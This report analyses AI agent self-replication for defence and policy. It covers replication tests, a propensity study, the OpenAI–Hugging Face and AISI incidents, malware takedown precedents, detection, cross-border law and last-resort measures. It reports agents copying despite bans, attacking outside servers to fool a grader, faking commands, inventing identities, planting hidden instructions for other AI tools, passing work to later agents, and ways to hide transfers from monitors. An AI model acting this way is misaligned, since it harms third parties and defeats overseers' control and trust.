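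Agents copied themselves most in the tests with the easiest access, and the test with the hardest target did not involve copying. Researchers have good reasons to design tests this way, partly because a worm able to defeat real defenses would be dangerous to build. But the separate results do not show that one model can both break into a hardened network and copy itself. The models that can break in are closed and probably far too large to run on a single processor, while those that have copied themselves are small and have beaten only weak targets.

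None of the tests included defenders who responded to attacks. This matters most for the Toronto result, because much of those agents' success came from repeated attempts, and an alert security team would allow fewer.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI has so far run only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so there is no direct comparison with an open-weight model. But in mid-2026 the institute found that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in hacking ability. If the same lag holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, between March and June 2027.

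The gap may be narrower for some skills. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that GLM-5.2 has caught up with Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. It advises skepticism about the exact percentages but describes the trend as real. However, finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. On Zero Energy, the models also had to combine what they learned across several systems over many hours.

The first open-weight model to reach that level will probably be too large for most machines that an agent could capture, and small models will take longer to catch up. GLM-5.2 was available by mid-2026, and Zhou and Freeman expected a small model to match it in their copying test by the end of the year, about six months later. If the same lag applies to hacking, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's present ability could fit on a single processor by about the last months of 2027. That date depends on two uncertain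 lags, and it would be later if small models improve more slowly.

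## Whether agents copy themselves without being told to

Palisade, Anthropic and the Fudan and Toronto researchers all told their agents to copy themselves or to spread, so their results can't show whether an agent would do so without being told to. To measure that, a researcher has to give the agent a reason and an opportunity to make copies without suggesting the idea, and then decide whether copying was a sensible way to do the job.

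That decision is hard because agents already start more copies as a normal part of their work. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, its frontier models can launch a few helper agents and divide a task among them. Copying is worrying when nobody authorized it or when it continues after it is no longer needed.

### Copies to keep a service running

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of an online service that ran on a cluster, a group of machines managed together. The agent was the service, so starting another copy of the service also started another copy of the agent. The copy included the weights if the model was open-weight, but with a closed model it included only the surrounding software, which kept sending its requests to the developer.

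The researchers used two scenarios and did not mention copying in either. In the overload scenario, requests came in too fast and the agent had to bring response times back to normal. In the removal scenario, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with 18 models from 2024 and 2025. They tested three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving 21 set-ups in total.

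Zhang and colleagues counted a replication when at least one new copy was running, and "overuse" when the agent made more copies than the task needed. In the overload scenario, for example, three running copies were enough.

| Out of 21 set-ups | Overload | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Made a new copy in at least one trial | 18 | 18 |
| Made too many copies in at least one trial | 14 | 11 |
| Made too many copies in at least half the trials | 7 | 8 |

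Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication. In each scenario, 11 of the 21 set-ups, just over half, made too many copies in at least two of ten trials. Only about a third did so in at least five.

The replications themselves are weak evidence of a dangerous inclination, because copying was the correct way to do the task. An engineer with an overloaded service would also start more copies of it. In the removal scenario, the researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent set up a separate group of copies that the automatic process would not remove, so what they call an escape was also the required solution. Five of the six closed set-ups did this at least once, compared with two of the 15 open-weight ones.

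Making more copies than needed is more informative, but it may reflect poor judgment more than a drive to multiply. In one transcript, an agent running on the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning had gone from one copy to two and saw that the load was still too high. It considered that the new copy might not be ready yet, and checked. Without reasoning, the same model tended to add several more copies at once. It made too many in seven of ten overload trials without reasoning and in five of ten with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

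A model's behavior in one scenario also didn't predict its behavior in the other. Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many copies under overload, but did so in nine of ten removal trials. Qwen2.5 72B made too many copies in all ten overload trials and in none of the removal trials. So a single propensity score for a model would mean little without a description of the situation.

### A ban and a threat of shutdown

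Zhang and colleagues then repeated the overload scenario with four of the set-ups, adding a rule that forbade the agent to use or interfere with the cluster's resources. In another version, they kept the rule and also warned that an agent would be shut down and replaced if it failed. The table shows the number of trials, out of ten, in which the agent made at least one copy.

| Model | No rule | Rule | Rule and shutdown threat |
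|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped copying altogether under the rule, but their figures show this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every trial.

They also see a sign that self-preservation can override a rule, because o4-mini copied itself in three trials when threatened and two when not. It made too many copies in two of the trials with a threat and in none without one. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and no other model copied itself more often when threatened.

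The results for Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B are more troubling, since both usually broke an explicit rule. But an agent could hardly relieve the overload without using some of the cluster's resources, so it had to break the rule or fail the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the task instead of breaking the rule.

The researchers had given these agents control of the cluster, so none of them had to break into anything. One command was enough to start more copies, and the cluster's owner could have deleted them all just as easily. The test measures what an agent does with permissions it already has, and is much weaker evidence about whether an agent would look for somebody else's machine.

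### An unsolvable test and 700 attackers

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went looking for other people's machines. The company had given them ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many found ways around both restrictions.

Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents launched in the tens of thousands. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to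 be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had a task they could not complete. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents kept trying for a long time, and OpenAI found that the longer they worked, the more they turned to forbidden methods.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 dataset servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application that another company's customer was running in the cloud. OpenAI's summary of what they obtained from Hugging Face lists no model weights. The agents' own model kept running on OpenAI's computers throughout.

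### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first account of the attack (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and said they had stolen solutions from Hugging Face's database. But METR's investigation found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the right answer to any task, but they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it.

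OpenAI's version of the grader did not make that check. The agents could have submitted the calculated answers and passed, so the attack did not improve their scores.

METR also examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader, 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 66 more broadly in shared infrastructure or credentials. Twenty-one wanted to help the other agents. Survival and self-copying were not among the seven motives on METR's list. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because AI agents sorted the reasoning, the investigators had no time to check the results in detail, and a wish for more computers could count as an interest in infrastructure.

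### Work that outlasted the agents

The agents did find ways to keep their work going after a run ended. The agent that started the main board was running low on budget when a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The older agent handed over its notes, and the new agent went on to direct hundreds of others. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems.

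None of this required moving any weights. Agents that run on the same model share its abilities, so a new agent with good notes can continue where another stopped. As long as the developer keeps launching new agents, they can carry on a project without copying themselves.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that the group could learn something. One concluded "Sacrifice rational" after others had urged it on, even though it still had a very large budget left. An agent with a strong drive to keep running should have refused. These agents seem to have put the shared project ahead of their own survival.

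The board also made each agent's own inclinations matter less. According to METR, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took off, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, though METR describes only one that refused to take part for that reason. Caution could also spread. When one agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher for access to a private dataset, ethical objections stopped the plan.

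This matters for replication, even though no agent on the board is known to have proposed it. A test of single agents might find that only one in a thousand looks for a way to copy itself. If that one posts a working method where the others can read it, far more than one in a thousand might use it.

### How OpenAI's agents were stopped

Most of the leading attackers stopped running at about the same time, early on July 12. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but does not know which one. Hugging Face shut out the remaining attackers on July 13. It disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

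OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19 and began stopping the tests. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. By July 23, staff had reported that every job using the research model or its close relatives was shut down, and the company had locked away the weights. On July 29, OpenAI found another version from the same family still in use and shut that down too.

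The company controlled all the hardware its models ran on, yet it needed ten days after the July 19 alert to find the last running version. It had also missed earlier chances. A monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on June 27, but the staff on duty decided the test did not have to stop.

### Fake identities and an open-source project

Later that month, AISI had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and turning off the developers' filters against hacking.

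In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents took no such actions in the 44 runs with the other five models. These figures are a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, because a single agent took most of the actions in one long effort, and some agents reused what others had left behind.

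In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to argue for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code. Agents also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and hid instructions where they expected other companies' AI tools to read and follow them. If the hidden instructions had worked, an agent would have spread its plan to other systems without copying its weights.

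AISI doesn't list copying a model among the most significant behaviors it found. It says the agents did not try to break out of their test environment or attack AISI's own systems. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

As at OpenAI, the agents seem to have acted this way partly because their task looked impossible. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI says this is only part of the explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI is also unsure whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet.

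Pinsent Masons also reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new models. This seems unlikely, because Hugging Face announced the attack five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, and AISI is a government body that does not sell models.

### Cases outside a laboratory

In both incidents, the agents reached outside systems, but their models stayed where the operators could switch them off, so neither is a confirmed case of replication in the wild.

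The closest thing to an unplanned case comes from Zhang and colleagues, who mention a user whose misconfigured agent kept adding copies without limit on the user's own cluster. They give no further details. The user could presumably delete the copies, so this was a costly malfunction rather than an escape.

The two incidents are weak evidence of how often open-weight agents exceed their instructions. Both involved closed models run by organizations that monitor their agents, keep records and publish what they find. OpenAI and Hugging Face realized that they were investigating the same attack because they had both found the same passwords and account name. If an open-weight agent on somebody's home computer attacked a stranger's server, there might be no second investigation to provide matching evidence. The server's owner would see an intrusion and probably assume that a person was behind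 it.

Open-weight models also lack some of the restraints that work for closed ones. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models break into systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and harness that ordinary ChatGPT customers get. A company can control both for a closed model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model chooses the instructions and harness themselves, and may choose carelessly.

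OpenAI also expects attackers to deliberately use groups of agents like those it saw in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that many other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as the models involved.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

People who agree on the facts of these incidents disagree about whether to call the agents rogue. Some think the agents were given a task and pursued it too far, while others think the incidents were an early stage of losing control of AI.

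Dubach takes the narrower view in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, arguing that the roughly 17,600 recovered actions he counts "do not make a rogue AI". He wants to separate what the models did from what the systems around them allowed. Much of the evidence fits this reading. The attack began with a test that called for hacking, many of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI had trained the main model to keep going. OpenAI also found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the system had become more common during training, which sometimes rewarded them.

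Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, takes a much more pessimistic view of the incident. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, says that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra cites the number of agents, their cooperation, the length of their projects and their efforts to falsify records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR studied, the agent faked an action by appearing to run one command while actually running another.

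If the agents were only pursuing their tasks, it is odd that so many worked on projects that could not help them and gave up their own chances for the group. Their behavior is also odd for agents slipping out of control, because they made so little effort to hide from people. The faked actions METR found were small tests, which the agents said they developed to fool the automated grader. Cotra acknowledges this but argues that agents with the same skills could easily have targeted human investigators.

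OpenAI's position lies between these two readings. It calls the behavior misaligned and the incident a "warning shot", but attributes it to a rare combination of circumstances. The two readings lead to different expectations about what the agents would do next, which matters more than the label.

### What each reading predicts about copying

If agents mainly pursue their tasks too far, they are likely to copy themselves when a copy would help with the task. A copy might provide more computing power, more time or a helper on another machine. Copying should then be rare where tasks are solvable and agents are allowed to give up. Clear rules should reduce it, as they did for two of the four models in Zhang's test. The copies would have no particular reason to hide once the task was done.

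If the incidents are a step toward loss of control, agents would be expected to try to keep copies running even when no task requires it, and to hide them from people. Cotra expects this to happen first inside an AI company, as a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running secretly on the company's own hardware. Cotra thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set one up by about the end of February 2027. The agents could then draw newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect it.

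A closed model would not have to steal its weights or cross a border to copy itself inside its developer's data center, because the weights and processors are already there. The first unauthorized copies of a frontier model might therefore appear there rather than on a stranger's server. An open-weight agent has no such data center to hide in, so it would have to take over other people's machines, as Palisade's agent did, or depend on a careless owner.

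The evidence on copying so far fits the narrower reading better. In Zhang's experiments, agents copied themselves when doing so solved the problem, and a threat of shutdown had little visible effect. In the summer's incidents, agents with access to other people's computers used it to work on their tests. It would be strong evidence for the other reading if an agent copied itself when no task called for it, or if a copy secretly kept itself running after the task was over.

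But even on the narrower reading, open-weight agents are not safe. OpenAI's agents had limited budgets, and their runs ended when the money ran out or their operator gave up. A replica on a hijacked server has no budget limit. If it had copied itself only to get more time for an impossible task, it could keep trying until somebody found the machine and turned it off.

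## Finding and shutting down copies in several countries

Police and security researchers have stopped worms and botnets that reached far more machines than any AI agent has. They usually found something all the infected machines shared, such as a web address, a software flaw or a set of control servers, and used it to stop them. Copies of an open-weight agent may share none of these. Responders would then have to find and stop them one at a time, often under another country's law.

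### The web address that stopped WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted files on Windows computers and demanded a ransom. It began spreading at 07:44 UTC on May 12, 2017, and stopped at 15:03 that day, according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*. It got into computers with EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked a month earlier.

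Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered. If the address responded, the copy shut itself down. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the address in the code and registered it without knowing that this would stop the worm. Hutchins (2017) explains in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* that he routinely looked for unregistered addresses that malware might use for control, and had registered several thousand in the past year.

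A single registration worked in every country at once, without police or courts. The security company Sophos reports that a few variants with different addresses appeared in the following days, and that researchers stopped them the same way. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes one such variant, whose copies were contacting the newly registered address about once a second.

The world was lucky that WannaCry had this switch. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and that NotPetya, a worm that used the same leaked tool a few weeks later, caused about $10 billion. It says worst-case versions of the two attacks could plausibly have cost around $100 billion.

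### Patching a single flaw

Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw before WannaCry appeared. Many organizations had not installed it because they could not interrupt their work, feared the patch would break other programs, or lacked the staff. Once they installed it, the worm had no other way in. Halstead and Righetti estimate that new worms based on the leaked tools would have worked for only about three months after the leak.

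Patching and better software design have made major worms rarer. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Recent major worms have come from states, and an attacker today would probably need to combine three or four flaws to do what EternalBlue did alone.

Patches do less against an agent that can switch to a different flaw, and they may also come too late. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the security firm Mandiant's annual report, says that attackers start exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch is released. Patching would still help against replicas, because copies of the same model with the same harness will probably try similar things first. If investigators learned which flaws the first replicas had used, owners of other machines could patch the flaws that later replicas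 would be most likely to try.

### Emotet in 2021

Emotet began in 2014 as malware that stole banking details. Its operators later sold access to the computers they had infected, and other criminals used it to install ransomware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that Emotet infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021.

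These computers took orders from several hundred servers around the world. Authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took over the servers in January 2021, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They had planned the operation for two years, according to Anderson's *Europol Announces Takedown of the Emotet Botnet*. The Hacker News (2021) reports that the authorities took down at least 700 servers and that Dutch police seized two central ones.

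Infected computers regularly downloaded new versions of Emotet, so the police then replaced the next version with their own file, which cut the computers off from the criminals. On April 25, 2021, the same file uninstalled Emotet. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* attributes this step to Germany's Federal Criminal Police. The file did not remove other malware that Emotet had already downloaded.

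Emotet returned in November 2021, when the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version on computers they controlled. Emotet's operators had a financial reason to rebuild it. The Hacker News cites British police figures showing that the Emotet group moved $10.5 million through one virtual-currency platform in two years, while spending almost $500,000 on its infrastructure.

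### PlugX from 2023 to 2025

PlugX is malware used for spying. Hackers working for the Chinese government used a version that spreads through USB flash drives, and later abandoned many of the machines it had infected. Those machines kept contacting one internet address for commands. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia took over that address for $7.

*Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), by Sekoia researchers, reports that 2.5 million different addresses in more than 170 countries contacted Sekoia's server over six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. Sekoia could have sent all these machines a command to delete the malware. According to SecurityWeek, it instead gave the data to national response teams and police and asked them to decide, because the command would have run on strangers' computers around the world.

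Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 were interested in removing the malware, and ten carried out the removal. Sekoia built a website where officials could choose which networks to clean. The campaign sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses under the supervision of French prosecutors and police.

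US authorities needed their own court orders to delete PlugX from computers in the United States. The Justice Department's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* describes nine warrants, the first obtained in August 2024 and the last expiring on January 3, 2025. The FBI first tested that the deletion command would not harm anything else on a computer. It then removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks and notified the owners through their internet providers.

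Even if the US figure and the 5,539 addresses do not overlap, they total fewer than 10,000, about a tenth of the addresses Sekoia saw on a typical day. The comparison is rough, because one address can serve a whole office. The command also missed offline computers and unplugged flash drives, and those drives could reinfect a cleaned machine. Anyone who acquired the old address could take over the remaining infected machines, so somebody has to keep control of it.

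| Case | What the machines shared | Countries taking part | Time | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | A web address in the code, and one flaw | None needed for the kill switch | About 7 hours | New variants within days, and unpatched computers |
| Emotet | Control servers and an update system | 8 | Two years of planning, then three months until removal | The botnet returned after about ten months |
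| PlugX | One control address | 10 in Sekoia's campaign | About 16 months | Infected flash drives, and most machines elsewhere |

Shutting down Qakbot, like shutting down Emotet and PlugX, required several governments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes an operation in seven countries against the botnet, which included more than 700,000 computers.

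### Which of these methods would work on replicas

The kill switch and the removal commands worked because the infected machines contacted an address that others could take over. A replica like Palisade's has its own weights, harness and prompt, and doesn't contact a central server. If police took over one replica's server, they couldn't use it to command the other replicas or get a list of their locations. Investigators counted Emotet's victims from seized servers and PlugX's from incoming connections, but replicas would leave no such central record.

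Someone who launches replicas for profit has to collect the money and will probably want to send new instructions. Police could look for the server or account used for this, as they did with Emotet. The Toronto worm also has a weak point, because its other copies depend on the few machines that run the model.

If no central system controls the replicas, investigators could trace them the way health officials trace an infected person's contacts. Each replica received its software from somewhere and may have passed it on, and records of those transfers may remain on the machine or with its internet provider. In Palisade's four-country run, every attacking machine also held the address of its next target. An investigator who found the Finnish replica could have traced the chain back to the United States and forward to India.

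However, investigators have to trace copies faster than the agent makes them, and the records they need may be gone. Kutscher notes that companies commonly keep their records for 90 days, while some intruders have stayed hidden for nearly 400. An agent with full control of a machine could also delete the records there. Records held by internet providers and hosting companies would be harder to destroy, but the police usually need a legal order to see them.

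### Signs that a machine holds a replica

The signs that Air and colleagues list appear at different stages. An agent first scans for machines to attack. The weights then arrive in a large transfer, a new inference server starts, and the replica uses the processor heavily for as long as it is working. Outsiders are most likely to see the scanning, because it reaches other people's machines, whose owners can complain to the hosting company.

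Air and colleagues name four complications: agents vary their transfers, agents vary their set-ups, ordinary AI work looks similar to copying, and a copy is usually finished before anyone has investigated an alarm. The resemblance to ordinary AI work is the most serious problem on machines that already run models, but it barely applies to most others. An accounting firm, for example, has no ordinary reason to send 54 GB from a graphics server to an unknown computer abroad at night. Owners could therefore detect much of the copying with simple rules about what each machine is supposed to do, without having to recognize a replica's files.

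An agent could hide the transfer by slowing it down. Sending 54 GB over ten days takes only about half a megabit per second, less than a video call uses. But each copy would then take more than ten days instead of an hour. The agent could copy itself to several targets at once, but that would increase the traffic. Monitoring could slow the spread even if it never caught a replica, because agents would have to copy themselves slowly to avoid detection.

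### Detection now takes 14 days

The median detection time has risen from the ten days that Air and colleagues used. Kutscher puts it at 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had got themselves hired as IT workers.

If it never failed or ran out of easy targets, a replica that made a copy every 30 to 60 minutes could make 336 to 672 copies in 14 days, compared with 240 to 480 in 10 days. The main lesson of the update is that detection got slower while agents got better at copying themselves.

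Mandiant's median may be a poor guide to how long replicas would last, though. It comes from intrusions that the firm investigated, many of them by people who took care to stay hidden. It also covers only the time until detection, and somebody still has to remove the replica and fix the weakness that let it in.

In 52% of Mandiant's cases, the organization found the first evidence of the intrusion itself, up from 43% a year earlier. The rest learned of it from outside, for example from the police or a ransom demand. A replica that needed nothing from the machine's owner would send no ransom demand, so outside warnings would have to come from the people it attacked next.

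### The defenses that the Toronto researchers propose

Guan and colleagues found several patterns in their worm's behavior that security software could look for. The copies reported back through unusual network ports, installed their own access keys and tried the same stolen passwords on machine after machine. But they warn that a real attacker could direct the same model to imitate normal traffic and delete the evidence of its activity.

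They therefore put more emphasis on reducing the ways an agent could break in. Organizations could use AI agents to search their own systems for weaknesses before an attacker does. They would also need to fix what the agents found, which is often slower because staff have to check that a patch works and does not break anything. Guan and colleagues want more of this checking to be automated, and they want better forecasts of how long a patch will take to arrive. Organizations could also remove software they don't need, so that they have less to patch.

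They also recommend limiting how far an intruder can get from one machine. A "zero-trust" network checks every request for access, even from a computer already inside. Segmentation divides the network into parts with little traffic between them. In the Toronto test, each of the 33 machines could reach the other 32, giving 1,056 possible routes. Splitting them into three isolated groups of 11 would have cut that to 330. Real offices can't isolate their departments completely, but they could put the few machines with large processors behind stricter barriers than the rest.

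These measures would also protect an organization against human intruders, so it could justify their cost even if it doesn't believe in AI worms. Their weakness is that the owners of neglected machines are the least likely to adopt them.

### Rented machines and hijacked machines

Suppose the machines in Palisade's four-country run had been in real use, and the owner of the Finnish server noticed a replica on it. The owner could shut that replica down immediately. What could happen to the other three would depend partly on whether they were running on rented or hijacked machines.

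If the agent or its sender had rented a machine, the hosting company could shut it down at once. Hosting contracts normally forbid attacks on other computers and let the company suspend a customer who breaks the rules. The company needs only a credible report, not a warrant or treaty, and it can do the same in every country where it has machines. Before shutting a machine down, it should copy the disk and memory, which may show where the replica came from and what it attacked next.

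The replica could try to rent elsewhere under another name. Whether it succeeds depends on how well hosting companies check their customers.

The owner of a hijacked machine is a victim and may depend on it. If a hospital's server holds a replica, shutting down the server could do more harm than the replica. It would often be better to block the server's connections to unfamiliar addresses and leave the hospital's own traffic alone. The owner can authorize this, and so can a hosting company if its contract allows it. If the machine is in the owner's building, outsiders may have to rely on the internet provider or the police.

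Reporting compromised machines to hosting companies and foreign authorities can achieve a good deal on its own. In the Emotet case, the FBI told more than 20 US hosting companies that criminals had taken over machines at more than 45 of their IP addresses. Its staff abroad passed hundreds more addresses to authorities in over 50 countries. The same method would apply unchanged to replicas, as long as somebody had their addresses.

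### Who may order a shutdown or enter a machine

If neither the owner nor the hosting company acts, the police need legal powers. All four countries have powers that could apply, although their legislators were not thinking of AI agents. The last column of the table concerns the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime.

| Country | Orders to hosting companies and networks | Remote entry by the police | Budapest Convention |
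|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Courts can issue warrants; in 2015 the telecom regulator used one to take down a botnet server in Toronto | Possible with a judge's general warrant | Member since 2015 |
| United States | Courts can issue warrants and injunctions | Possible with a warrant under Rule 41 | Member since 2007 |
| Finland | The communications agency, Traficom, can order the disconnection of equipment that causes serious disruption | The Coercive Measures Act allows remote searches | Member since 2007 |
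| India | The national response team, CERT-In, can direct data centers and service providers to act | The government can authorize monitoring of a computer; its power to delete software remotely is less clear | Not a member as of 2025 |

The US has the most developed rules on remote entry. Before 2016, a judge could normally approve searches only within one court district, which made botnets hard to deal with. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now lets one judge approve a remote search of hacked computers in five or more districts. The FBI used this rule for its part of the Emotet operation (Newman, *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*). An ordinary local warrant would be enough for a single copy at a known US address.

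Rule 41 does not authorize the FBI to enter computers in other countries. Most governments would regard such entry as a violation of their sovereignty, and it could be a crime under local law. The Emotet operation avoided this problem because foreign police changed the file on a server in their own territory, and the FBI asked a US court to approve what the file would do on US computers. Replicas would have no shared server to change, so the police in each country would have to enter or disconnect the machines there.

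These powers are also harder to use against an agent that acts alone, because most of them depend on a suspected crime. The US rule for machines in several districts applies to investigations of criminal damage to computers, a crime only a person can commit. Investigators could probably still get a warrant at first, since they would have good reason to suspect a human sender, but it would be harder if they established that there was none. Canada's and India's computer crime laws also assume a human offender. Traficom's power to disconnect equipment, however, depends on the disruption the equipment causes, whoever is to blame.

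### How a request crosses a border

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, has about 80 members. Each must have a contact point staffed at all hours. If Finnish police wanted the records of the US machine, they could ask the US contact point to have them preserved, and the hosting company would then have to keep them for at least 60 days. Preservation would not stop the machine or let the Finnish police read the records.

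Finland would normally send a formal request for legal assistance to obtain the records or have US police seize the machine. Officials in both countries would check the request, and a US court might have to approve it. Palisade's agent needed less than an hour per country to copy itself, but a review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests.

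As a shortcut, the convention lets police in one member country read data stored in another if the person entitled to disclose it agrees. The owner of a hijacked server in Canada could open its records to Finnish investigators the same day. Most victims would have good reason to agree, but someone would have to find and convince them first.

India could not use the convention's channels, but it has legal assistance treaties with the United States and Canada and belongs to a separate emergency contact network that the G7 countries set up. National response teams also exchange warnings informally. These links may be enough to get an Indian hosting company to act, though they guarantee fewer steps if it refuses.

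The UN cybercrime convention could eventually fill this gap, because it includes similar arrangements for preserving and sharing evidence. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it. But neither India nor the United States signed when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Human rights groups and technology companies also object that authoritarian governments could use it to obtain data on their critics.

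Finland has a faster route to evidence. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let an authority in one member state order data directly from a service provider's office or representative in another. The provider must hand over the data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency that threatens life or critical infrastructure. The rules also cover companies from outside the EU that offer services there, wherever they store the data. If the company hosting the Canadian machine does so, Finnish investigators might be able to get customer records for the machine without asking Canada.

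Like most of these agreements, the EU rules were written to collect evidence for a trial. They can help investigators follow replicas from one machine to the next, but nobody can use an evidence order to switch a machine off. The quickest lawful way to do that is still to call the hosting company or the owner, with the local police as a backup. Agreeing in advance on whom to call and what proof they need could save more time than a new treaty.

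### Last resorts

If all this failed, governments might consider measures that affect everyone. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the US research organization RAND, examines three such measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. The paper assumes an AI that threatens the survival of the government or of humanity, which is far beyond what a population of Qwen replicas could do today.

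The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Vermeer doubts that this would work, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and data centers may be especially well shielded. The pulses could also wreck power grids, and other nuclear powers might take the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

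Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States might find it easiest to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organizations that run its central "root" servers have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, as stored copies of the records expired. But software can connect by numerical address alone. Palisade's agents already had the address of each target, so losing the name system would not have stopped them from finding the next machine, although it might have stopped them from downloading the software for a replica.

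Cutting physical connections would be more thorough but much harder. Networks connect at more than 1,000 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but some routes would remain. The disruption could do enormous damage to hospitals, banks, power companies and public safety.

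An internet shutdown would leave every existing replica running, since each has its own copy of the weights. It would stop most new copying, but defenders would lose the connections they use to distribute patches and coordinate the cleanup. Copying could start again when the internet came back, unless defenders had removed the replicas by hand.

Vermeer thinks a third option, specialized AI tools, is more promising but highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power a rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunters could run on large data centers, while the rogue AI would have to rely on stolen machines. But giving the hunters enough freedom to defeat it would also make them harder to control.

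A small-scale precedent is Welchia, a worm released by an unknown author in 2003. It removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and tried to install the missing patch, but its scanning overloaded many of the networks it was meant to help. A hunter sent into other people's computers would also face the legal problems that the PlugX team avoided by letting each country decide.

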